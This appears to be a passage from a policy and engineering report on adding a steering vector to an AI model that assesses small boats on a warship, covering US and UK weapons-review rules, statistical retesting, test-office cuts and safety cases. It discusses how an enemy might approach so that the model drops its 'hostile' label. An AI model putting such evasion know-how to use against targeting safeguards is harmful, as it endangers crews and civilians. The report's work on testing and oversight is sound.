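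If a "hostile" label can release a weapon by itself, the weapon is autonomous, but it may still fall under the exemption for supervised defence of a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack. An attack by a swarm of explosive drone boats would fit the exemption well. Boats with people aboard are a harder case, because the 2012 directive expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption and the 2023 text limits it to "materiel targets". A navy might argue that it is targeting the boat and not its crew. If that argument were accepted, the version of the ship's system with the least human control could receive a new vector without any senior review.

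The table applies the directive to each installation. The entries are inferences from its wording.

| Role of the model | New senior review for the vector? | Testing under Section 3? | Legal review under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | No | No | No |
| Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part of an exempt autonomous weapon | No, while its use stays within the exemption | Yes | Yes |
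| Part of an autonomous weapon that passed senior review | Yes, if the difference is substantial and outside the approved scope | Yes | Yes |

### The order to revise the directive

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. In it, the White House argued that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to adapt commercial and open-source models. It also called for rigorous testing and for steerable AI, which it defined as AI whose internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives. It sought to stop suppliers from materially modifying a system without government approval. These provisions do not establish when a modified weapon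 needs another review.

Delay can also lead to deaths. While the ship waits for permission to use the vector, its model keeps classifying skiffs as hostile. An enemy may also change tactics faster than a committee can meet. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be out of date within six months and that the people writing it have to consider what adversaries are bringing to the battlefield. These are good reasons to review small corrections faster but weaker reasons to skip testing, because a vector that corrects the error with skiffs but makes the model miss attackers is worse than the original fault.

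In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that after such an incident an ally might withdraw permission for US forces to use its bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. Two of them also cover decision-support systems, which the directive excludes, but none deals with changes to a weapon after approval.

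Others are less worried. Michael Horowitz, who as a Pentagon official was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to put reliability first. He has an obvious attachment to the document, but its broad wording supports his view, since the five grounds for a new review can cover methods that did not exist in 2023. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the directive does not guarantee this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

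No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December. As the deadline arrived, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, still treated the update as not yet written. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a report on plans for a new military command for drones and other autonomous weapons, does not mention a revised directive either. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the June memorandum also provided for a classified annex. Without a public text, it is unclear whether the threshold for modified weapons will change. Planning for the new command has continued in the meantime, and it is due to begin work by October 2027.

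### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also covers waivers under any successor directive. But a service that decides a vector is too minor for senior review does not need a waiver, so Congress would receive no notice.

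The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 goes further. It would write the existing review process into law and require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a weapon whose model is steered, such records would be useful only if they included the steering vector and its strength. The draft relies heavily on the operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

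The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under the bill as introduced, each approval would expire after three years, and the weapon would need another review. The bill would also turn the directive's rules on new operating states and the state transition matrix into law. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct the reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would lose the power to withhold approval.

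A fixed approval period catches gradual changes that nobody thought worth reporting. It is less useful against sudden ones, because a vector installed a month after an approval could run for 35 months before the next review. The bill also extends an approval only to a "substantially similar variant" of the weapon, whereas the directive keeps a modified weapon covered unless it differs substantially. A vector with moderate effects might leave a weapon neither substantially similar nor substantially different, so the weapon would need review under the bill but not under the directive. A supplier could argue that a steered weapon is the same weapon and not a variant, in which case its approval would run for the full three years.

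The House pays more attention to decision support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The ship's model would fall under those guidelines even if it only displayed assessments on a screen. The House Armed Services Committee also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly in the draft, so it evidently wanted faster deployment as well as more control.

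Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence systems would be exempt. The check would protect the fishing boats whatever errors a vector caused, provided the second source was accurate. It would not catch an attacker the steered model failed to flag, because there would be no target to verify.

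None of these bills was law by late July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that an attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, and that the House passed its version of the authorisation act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July.

### Weapons reviews of modified weapons

The legal review of a weapon has its own rules about changes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires the treaty's parties to carry out a weapons review whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target is unlawful.

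The article does not define "new" or mention modifications. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, and to review later changes to weapons that have already passed review. A change that affects whom a weapon attacks should require a new review, because the purpose of the review is to find out what the weapon will do in use. A state that took a narrow view could still argue that steering a target classifier does not alter its function.

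The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and conducts weapons reviews under its own policy. Paragraph 2.9.c of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires a legal review of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Unlike the rule on senior review, this requirement is not limited to substantial modifications. Read literally, it covers every new vector in a weapon. Lawyers could hardly review each one fully, so they would presumably clear most of them quickly by relying on the earlier review.

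The legal importance of a change can differ greatly from its technical size. A vector that halved the range of the ship's weapon might raise no legal problem at all. But suppose the weapon sometimes stops attacking boats when they slow down, and engineers add a weak vector that makes it keep the "hostile" label for longer. In tests against moving boats, the results barely change. At sea, however, the weapon might keep firing on a boat that has stopped because its crew have surrendered. The law of war prohibits attacks on people who are surrendering, so a lawyer would want to know about this vector.

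The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive let the deputy secretary waive senior review in urgent cases but expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version omits that exclusion. The legal review probably still applies, because paragraph 2.9.c is outside the part of the directive that the deputy secretary can waive. A revision could usefully restore the old wording.

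Whether decision support needs review is again less certain. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and the way a force chooses its targets is arguably a method. On that view, a party to the protocol should review the ship's model, and any vector that changes its assessments, even if the model has no connection to the guns. States differ in how broadly they interpret the article, and many do not publish their reviews.

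Because AI systems change often, some international lawyers propose reviewing them throughout their service life. One way is to repeat the review on a schedule. The bill in the U.S. Senate would do this indirectly, because approvals would expire after three years and a new approval would require an updated legal review, among other things. However, the under secretary could temporarily waive that review if forces were deploying the weapon in a conflict, when an unlawful change would do the most harm.

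Another way is to review each change as it occurs. This catches the vector that prolongs attacks on stationary boats, but only if somebody tells the lawyers about it and tests the weapon against stationary boats. A continuous review would add information from operations, such as how often the weapon labels civilian vessels hostile. The directive already requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's environment, data and use, and separately for changes in its design, which should provide much of this information. The lawyers would have to specify which results they need, because an engineer watching overall accuracy might not notice that all the new errors involved boats trying to surrender.

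## What earlier tests show about a modified model

The navy has already paid to test the ship's original model and would like some of the test results to count as evidence for the steered one. How much of this evidence counts depends on how often the two models behave differently, which testers can measure.

### How much a clean test proves

A model that has become too cautious might fail to flag a boat that is attacking. Call this a dangerous error. (Flagging a fishing skiff is dangerous too, but the vector is meant to reduce that error.) Let p be the probability of a dangerous error on a contact picked at random. The probability that n independent contacts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

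(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model completes n trials without a dangerous error, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate of such errors is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the original model completed 3,000 trials without a dangerous error, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test about one time in 20. A single dangerous error in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

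The bound covers all contacts, but few of them are attackers. If attackers make up 2% of the test set, as in the earlier example, 3,000 contacts include only 60. Catching all 60 shows only that the model misses fewer than about 5% of attackers, since 3/60 is 0.05. To support a stronger claim, testers need many more attacks, most of which will have to be simulated.

### Too many configurations to test one by one

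Suppose the engineers supply four vectors and give each one five settings, counting "off" as a setting. The model then has 5⁴ = 625 configurations. Vectors can interfere with one another, so tests of each vector alone would not be enough. At 3,000 trials per configuration, the full programme needs

625 × 3,000 = 1,875,000 trials

and a fifth vector would raise the total to more than 9 million.

Even the full programme would pass some bad configurations. If every configuration had a true error rate of 0.1%, about 31 of the 625 would still pass by chance. To have 95% confidence in all 625 at once, testers would need about 9,400 error-free trials of each configuration, or 5.9 million in total.

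Combinatorial testing reduces the number of configurations to test by covering every pair of settings from different vectors instead of every combination. For four vectors with five settings each, 25 well-chosen configurations are enough. Testing them takes 75,000 trials, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three vectors are on together. The navy could also prohibit most of the combinations, which would then need no testing.

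### Comparing the modified model with the original

A cheaper method uses the evidence from the original model. Whenever the modified model makes a dangerous error, the original either makes the same error on that contact or does not. The errors they share cannot be more frequent than the original's errors, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + p(new errs where old did not)

The modified model can make a new error only where its output differs from the original's. Testers can therefore run both models on the same contacts, automatically discard those where the outputs match, and ask experts to judge the rest.

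Suppose they run both models on 30,000 contacts and the outputs differ on 600. The experts examine those 600 and find no attacker that the steered model missed and the original caught. By the rule of three, the vector adds a risk of at most

3 / 30,000 = 0.01%

The divisor is 30,000, not 600, because the 29,400 contacts with matching outputs also count as trials in which the vector added no error. Adding the original model's bound of 0.1% gives the steered model a total error rate of at most about 0.11%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so testers can have at least 90% confidence in the total.

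The comparison needs 600 expert judgements to support the bound of 0.11% at 90% confidence, while a fresh test of the steered model, without the old evidence, would need about 2,100. If the vector changed more than about 7% of outputs, the comparison would need more judgements than the fresh test. The comparison is much more efficient at measuring the added risk alone. To establish a bound of 0.01% from a fresh test, experts would have to judge 30,000 contacts.

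Testing quickly reveals a bad vector. In the earlier example, steering removed the "hostile" label from four attackers among 1,000 contacts. Those four new errors put the upper bound on the added risk at about 0.9%, nine times the total risk that the testers had accepted for the original model. The true total may be lower than the bound, because the inequality leaves out any errors that the vector corrects.

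If engineers compare each modified version only with the one before, the bound rises and the guaranteed confidence falls with every change. After ten changes, the bound is 0.1% + 10 × 0.01% = 0.2%, and the guaranteed confidence is 45%, because 11 separate claims each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Comparing the latest version directly with the original keeps the bound at 0.11% and the confidence at 90%, provided that the latest version still agrees with the original on most contacts.

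A steered language model may word almost all 30,000 assessments differently, and comparing the full texts would then save the experts no work. Testers who compare only the labels may miss an assessment that keeps the word "hostile" but describes the boat so mildly that an officer hesitates. A reasonable compromise is to compare the labels on every contact and have officers read a random sample of the texts. That sample would support a separate and much weaker bound.

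DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems, lists this kind of comparison as differential testing, which it defines as treating any inconsistency between similar programs as a sign of a fault. With steering, many inconsistencies are intended, because the navy wants the skiffs to lose their labels. Somebody who understands the contacts therefore has to sort the corrections from the new errors.

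### What the comparison depends on

The test contacts must resemble those the ship will meet, and they must be independent. Thirty thousand sensor updates from 300 boats are closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and 300 trials without a failure support an upper bound of only 1% on the failure rate. The engineers also must not have used the test contacts to build or tune the vector. The Department of Defense manual calls for an independent test dataset that developers never see, with unfamiliar and erroneous inputs as well as ordinary ones. If a comparison reveals a missed attacker and the engineers adjust the vector to fix it, they need new contacts for the next comparison.

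A trial also has to be long enough to show whether one changed answer affects later ones, which can happen when the ship's model keeps its earlier assessments in the conversation. Testers who restart the model for each contact would miss this effect. They could capture it by treating a whole watch as one trial, but they would then have far fewer trials.

Because of randomness, even the original model can give two different answers about the same boat. If testers give both models the same random numbers, fewer outputs differ by chance and the experts have less to check. Testers should also compare repeated runs of the original to see how many differences arise without any modification. If the ship runs with randomness on, they should leave it on for the test, because otherwise they would be testing a different system.

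The bound also depends on how reliably the experts recognise dangerous errors. If they catch a fraction r of these errors, a clean result supports a bound of 3/(r × n) instead of 3/n. The bound on added risk barely rises if they catch nine in ten, but it doubles to 0.02% if they catch only half. Testers can estimate r by including known errors among the answers the experts review. They should not tell the experts which model produced which answer.

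Even if testers meet all these conditions, the bound applies only to contacts that arrive by chance, and an enemy chooses how to approach. Suppose the steered model drops the "hostile" label whenever a fast boat slows down briefly and trails a net. Ordinary traffic might do this once in 50,000 contacts, so the comparison would probably include no such case. An enemy who discovered the trick would use it in every attack, and the error rate in those attacks would be close to 100%.

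Testing more random contacts would not solve this problem. Testers have to search for weaknesses as an enemy would, and the manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include evasion, in which an opponent manipulates inputs to deceive the model. The 600 differing contacts are a good place to start, since they show where the vector has the most effect. But no accepted formula turns a search that finds no weaknesses into a bound on p, because the result depends on the testers' skill.

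### Confidence carried over from older software

Engineers faced similar questions earlier with conventional software. A common rule for safety-critical programs is that one that fails a test must, once repaired, pass the whole test again as if it were new. *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that this rule is not always cautious. Starting again discards the trials the program passed, which seems cautious, but it also discards the failure, which was evidence that the program might contain other faults. A repaired program may therefore need a longer test than the one it failed.

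Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao later studied replacements that assessors believe to be improvements, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020). They showed that the old system's record is not always a safe starting point for assessing the new one, because combining it with failure-free tests of the new system can give too favourable a result, even if the new system really is better.

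A simple example shows why. Suppose assessors think the original model is equally likely to be faultless or to have a fault that causes errors on 1% of contacts. A modification leaves a faultless model alone and reduces a faulty one's rate to 0.1%, so it never makes matters worse. The modified model then passes 1,000 trials. Assessors who still assume a rate of 1% will conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent, because such a fault would have shown itself. But a fault with a rate of 0.1% would escape 1,000 trials about 37% of the time, so the probability that it remains is

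0.37 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 27%

The paired comparison avoids this problem because it bounds the added errors directly and does not assume that the vector is an improvement. The experiments on side effects give little reason to trust that a change will do only what its engineers intended, so the navy's engineers would need measurements to support a claim that greater caution can only make the model safer.

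### The US manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense manual leaves most decisions about retesting to each programme. The programme manager must set criteria that will trigger further operational testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may require such testing. The manual doesn't specify how large a change must be to require retesting, or how many trials the retesting needs.

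The table lists its main provisions on change. The second column is an inference, since the manual does not mention steering.

| Provision in the manual | Application to a steering vector |
|---|---|
| Criteria that trigger testing after fielding | A programme could list any new vector, layer or strength as a trigger |
| Data and model versioning that shows how the inputs or outputs of AI components have changed | The record should identify the vector and its settings as well as the weights |
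| Regression testing as models are trained | Unclear, because steering involves no training |
| An account of how changing performance relates to earlier tests | A paired comparison would supply one |
| Support for monitoring, and for reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode | Setting the strength to zero restores the original computation |

The uncertainty over regression testing is a weakness in the manual's drafting. A supplier could argue that the tests need not be repeated because no training took place. The manual partly answers this by separately requiring test agencies to support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness, including those from "intentional model updates", and a new steering vector is arguably such an update. A programme could remove the doubt by adding steering and editing to its own list of triggers for regression testing.

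### Guidance on testing generative models

The manual's biggest limitation for steering is that paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Generative AI produces content such as text or images. The ship's model drafts threat assessments, so it falls outside the manual, even though the manual covers simpler decision aids.

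The manual would cover a model that only sorted contacts into categories and that engineers had trained on labelled examples. The navy could therefore bring the labelling under the manual by splitting the system into a classifier that assigns the labels and a language model that writes the text. A vector applied only to the language model could not change a label, but it could still change how the officers understood it.

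Generative systems are still subject to some testing requirements despite the exclusion. The Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing, DoDI 5000.98, presumably still applies, and the directive on autonomous weapons has its own retesting rule, which applies if the model is part of a weapon. Neither document contains the manual's procedures for AI, such as those on independent datasets. The manual is also inconsistent about excluding generative systems, because it tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault in "generated content".

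No revised manual appears to have come out by early December 2026, though a broader revision of test policy may eventually produce one. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which urged the Pentagon to update its test policies. The Pentagon planned a revision, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026.

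Other guidance only partly fills the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, so it cannot replace rules for operational testing, even if it addresses generative models. The Pentagon's chief AI office has also worked on a toolkit for generative AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

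In December 2025, meanwhile, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give its 3 million personnel access to leading generative models, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Most uses of these models are probably far less dangerous than assessing contacts on a warship, but the technology has reached users ahead of the operational test procedures.

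### Cuts to the operational test office

The office that issued the manual has also become much smaller. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a Department of Defense order titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. It also ended the office's contractor support within a week. In it, Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

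The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones. Its figures add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The naval warfare team, which would be the most relevant to the ship, fell from 15 posts to 6 and then rose to 8.

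The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the removals, so the staff cuts do not explain all of the drop. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

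That warning comes from people whose office had just lost most of its civilian posts, and GAO reports it as a risk without identifying a weapon that failed as a result. The armed services have their own test agencies, so the navy could still run a paired comparison without the Pentagon office. But there is now less independent checking of whether the navy chose representative contacts and counted its trials honestly. A non-specialist could easily approve a plan that treats 30,000 updates from 300 boats as 30,000 trials.

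The reorganisation also disrupted the office's access to old test data for about two months, when work stopped on a support contract, GAO found. The data were in a repository that a contractor managed. Anyone who relies on the original model's tests needs the full record, including the contacts, the settings and the outputs. If the navy has kept only a statement that the model passed, it will have to test the original again before it can rely on a comparison with the modified model.

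### The 2026 audit of AI oversight

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO found problems with staffing and with coordination between the department's organisations. It recommended that the chief AI office define the roles and meeting schedule of its coordinating council and address the staff shortage.

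The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By February 2026 the division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and EconoTimes reports that officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

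The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Without monitoring, a navy would struggle to notice that a vector works less well at sea than it did in the laboratory. The answers show that a monitoring plan cannot be assumed, but they do not show how often one is missing, because ten chosen cases cannot represent all 378, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025.

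### The case for faster testing

The Pentagon's leaders argue that slow testing also causes casualties. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth has said the department should accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. According to NPR, he called military AI a race in a January 2026 speech and said that moving too slowly endangered national security more than "imperfect alignment" did.

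That month the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy built on this argument. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the strategy includes testing and certification among the areas where the department wants to remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in a statute. The AI test manual is a department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but it could not waive operational testing that Congress requires by law.

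For a single vector, speed and evidence conflict less than this debate suggests. A computer can run both models on 30,000 contacts without supervision. If an expert needs five minutes to check each of the 600 differences, the work takes 50 hours, or ten hours each for five people. Collecting a representative set of contacts is the slow part, but the navy can do that before anyone needs a vector. GAO likewise treats modern testing as a way to deliver weapons sooner, because programmes have blamed some of their delays on problems found during testing.

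The old evidence is harder to reuse when the model is replaced. Under the strategy, suppliers should be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is a main criterion for future purchases. A new model may disagree with its predecessor on so many contacts that comparing them saves no work. Testers would then have to establish a new value of p(old), which takes 3,000 trials without a failure for a bound of 0.1%, or 100 a day for a month. Engineers would also have to recompute every vector for the new weights and compare each steered version with the unsteered new model.

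## Safety cases for systems whose behaviour changes

A clean paired comparison lets the navy put an upper limit on the risk that the vector adds, but only for contacts like those in the test. Engineers still have to explain why the ship will meet similar contacts, why the crew will keep the vector at the tested strength and why the remaining risk is acceptable. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

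### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one can be supported with evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to an AI-enabled simulation of British airspace, describes the other parts of a safety case. The context states where and how people will use the system. A strategy groups related claims, for example by component. Assumptions are recorded so that reviewers can challenge them.

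Suppose the ship has a small crane for lifting its rescue boat. A very short safety case for it might read:

- Claim: the crane can safely lift the loaded boat.
- Context: the crew use it in waves of up to two metres.
- Argument: the crane is strong enough if it can hold twice the weight of the loaded boat.
- Evidence: it held 4 tonnes in a test.
- Assumption: the loaded boat weighs no more than 2 tonnes.

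Later, engineers fit a heavier engine, which brings the boat's weight to 2.1 tonnes. Under the safety argument, the crane must now be able to hold 4.2 tonnes. An inspector who checked only the crane would miss this, because the crane has not changed and would pass the same test again.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the argument a defeater. Rust that formed after the crane's test would be one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about ways to characterise and manage defeaters, so that reviewers can see which doubts have been answered and which remain open.

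There is no objective standard for passing a safety case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in a German project on certifying AI found it hard to agree on criteria that would ensure two auditors reached the same verdict on the same case. They also saw a conflict between ensuring safety and protecting trade secrets, because the supplier, manufacturer and operator would have to build one case together. The supplier of the ship's model might refuse to disclose how it made the vector, and the navy would then have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

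### British defence practice

The British armed forces have used safety cases for many years. Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires contractors to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. Only an accountable person, usually a ministry official or commander, can decide that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

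The standard covers a system's military effectiveness only where a failure would put lives at risk. Missing an attacker would qualify, since the attacker could kill the crew.

Contractors must record the exact configuration of each item they deliver, assess how planned and unplanned changes affect safety, and update the safety case so that it remains valid. If ten ships used different vectors, each would need its own record. But a note in the standard weakens the duty to update. Under the note, the case for a particular configuration should be amended immediately, but somebody has to weigh the cost of new documents against the loss of accuracy. A contractor could use this note to justify leaving a small vector out of the case.

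Two other rules suit steering well. Contractors installing a change must plan, as far as is reasonably practicable, for a return to the previous configuration. Once a permanent solution to a risk is in place, they must also remove any temporary modifications made to manage it. If the steering vector is a stopgap until engineers can retrain the model, contractors must remove it once the new model is in place.

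Contractors must also look for counter-evidence, meaning signs that a system may not meet its safety requirements, and review the safety case against in-service data. The reports of fishing skiffs labelled as attackers are counter-evidence for the ship's original model, so its safety case needs revision even if the navy never installs the vector.

A companion standard, 00-055, covers the safety of programmable elements, such as software and the data it uses. A steering vector is data that could contribute to a hazard, so it probably falls within that standard, though this is an inference. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), names 00-055 as the primary standard for software and notes that machine learning is the only kind of AI the standard addresses.

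JSP 936 binds ministry staff who develop or use AI. Unlike the US directive on autonomous weapons, it covers decision support, so it would apply to the ship's model even if the model only displayed assessments on a screen. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. The table lists its main requirements for AI in service. The last column is an inference, because JSP 936 does not mention steering.

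| What staff have to do | Status | Application to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether the AI is still operating in the conditions approved for it | Must | Compare local boats and traffic with the test contacts |
| Monitor its performance at an appropriate rate | Must | Track errors separately with the vector on and off |
| Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Should | Have an officer check assessments before anyone acts on them |
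| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must | Treat a new vector as an update |
| Show that performance remains satisfactory after a substantive change to the host system | Must | Retest after installing the hook |
| Have procedures for assuring any AI that is intended for modification | Must | Agree the procedures before the first vector arrives |

JSP 936's rule on updates suits runtime changes better than its US counterpart, because it gives new training data only as an example of an update, whereas the US manual ties regression testing to training. Another rule in JSP 936 requires staff to keep all data that influence an AI system's output under configuration control. Read literally, this includes steering vectors and system prompts, but a supplier could argue that the rule covers only data for machine learning, because it appears among provisions on that subject.

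"Appropriate rate" could mean every hour or every year. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the duties of monitoring and continuing assurance do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined JSP 936 in June 2026 and identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate. The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

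### Hazard lists in the United States

US programmes organise the same work around the list of hazards that Military Standard 882E requires. After fielding, engineers update the list to account for changes to software, users and missions.

The standard also requires more work on software that has more control over a hazard. Suppose the worst outcome is a death. Software that can cause it without any chance for a person to intervene needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software that only informs an operator's decision does not need the analysis of design and code. Adding a vector changes neither the worst outcome nor the software's role, so the required work stays the same. Analysing the code would also reveal little about the vector's effect.

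British contractors keep a hazard list too, so the two systems overlap a good deal. The main difference is that British contractors must also explain, in a safety case, why the list and the evidence are good enough. This matters when a change creates a hazard that nobody has listed. The framework proposed by Kapusta and colleagues would bring US practice closer to the British model. It requires a structured argument, and reassessment both at regular intervals and after major changes, but it does not define a major change or set an acceptable level of risk.

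### An argument for the ship's vector

No armed force appears to have published a safety case for a steered model, so the argument below is an illustration. Its main claim is that the model, with one named vector at one tested strength, is acceptably safe for helping officers assess small boats. The context identifies the weights, layer, serving software, sensors and waters. The case assumes that officers make every decision to fire. Five claims support the main one:

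1. The vector reduces the known fault.
2. It adds no unacceptable hazard.
3. It stays within its tested strength.
4. The crew will notice any failure in time.
5. Switching the vector off restores the approved behaviour.

Evidence for the first claim has to come from skiffs that the engineers did not use to make the vector. Suppose the original model labels 60 of 200 such skiffs hostile. With the vector on, 40 of them lose the label and 4 others gain it, so 24 are labelled hostile. If the vector had no useful effect, labels would be as likely to appear as to disappear, and a split at least this favourable among 44 changes would occur by chance less than once in 100 million trials.

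The vector worsened the results for four boats, and all four might be of a type common in the next port. Tan and colleagues found such reversals for every behaviour they tested. The navy can address this objection by reporting changes in both directions and looking for features that the four boats share. If they are all wooden boats with a weak radar return, the safety case should exclude such boats until engineers fix the problem. With this limit, the first claim is the easiest of the five to support.

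The second claim needs a limit as well as evidence, because tests can show that a risk is acceptable only after someone has decided how much risk to accept. The navy would list the ways greater caution could hurt people, then use the paired comparison to put an upper bound on the rate of new dangerous errors. The vector moves some of the risk from fishermen to the crew, and an accountable official has to decide whether that is justified. The official should set the limit before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever the tests found.

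A harder problem is that an enemy may look for an approach that suppresses the "hostile" label, which the paired comparison does not cover. Testers can search for such approaches first, and the navy can forbid use of the vector when it expects an attack, but the testers may miss some. The safety case should record this possibility as an open defeater, so that the official who accepts the risk knows about it.

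For the third claim, inspectors can check that the software rejects any untested value of α and that the ship's log records the value in use. But the same α can have a stronger effect on some inputs than on others. Suppose the vector has length 2 and α is 0.5, so the hook adds a push of length 1. If the activations have length 10, the push is 10% of their size. If an unusually short contact report produces activations of length 4, the same push is 25%. The navy can address this by measuring the ratio during testing and switching the vector off for inputs whose ratio falls outside the tested range. The safety case must also prohibit a second vector, since the two could reinforce each other.

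The fourth claim depends on time. A boat detected 8 kilometres away and closing at 20 metres per second arrives in 400 seconds. If the crew need 150 seconds to identify and stop it, they have to notice a missing "hostile" label within 250 seconds. An officer who checks every unlabelled boat at five-minute intervals could be 50 seconds too late, whereas checks every three minutes would leave a margin of 70 seconds. Evidence for this claim should come from exercises in which real officers face simulated attackers that the model fails to label.

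Officers may check less carefully once they trust the model, especially on a long quiet watch. The navy could run unannounced drills throughout the deployment to see whether the intervals are slipping. A separate monitor could also alert the crew when the steered and unsteered models disagree, but not when both fail to detect the same boat.

Engineers can test part of the fifth claim by running a set of contacts through the original model, switching the vector on and then off, and running the set again. Matching outputs show only that the model has returned to its earlier state. The claim still fails if anything around the model adapted to the vector while it was on.

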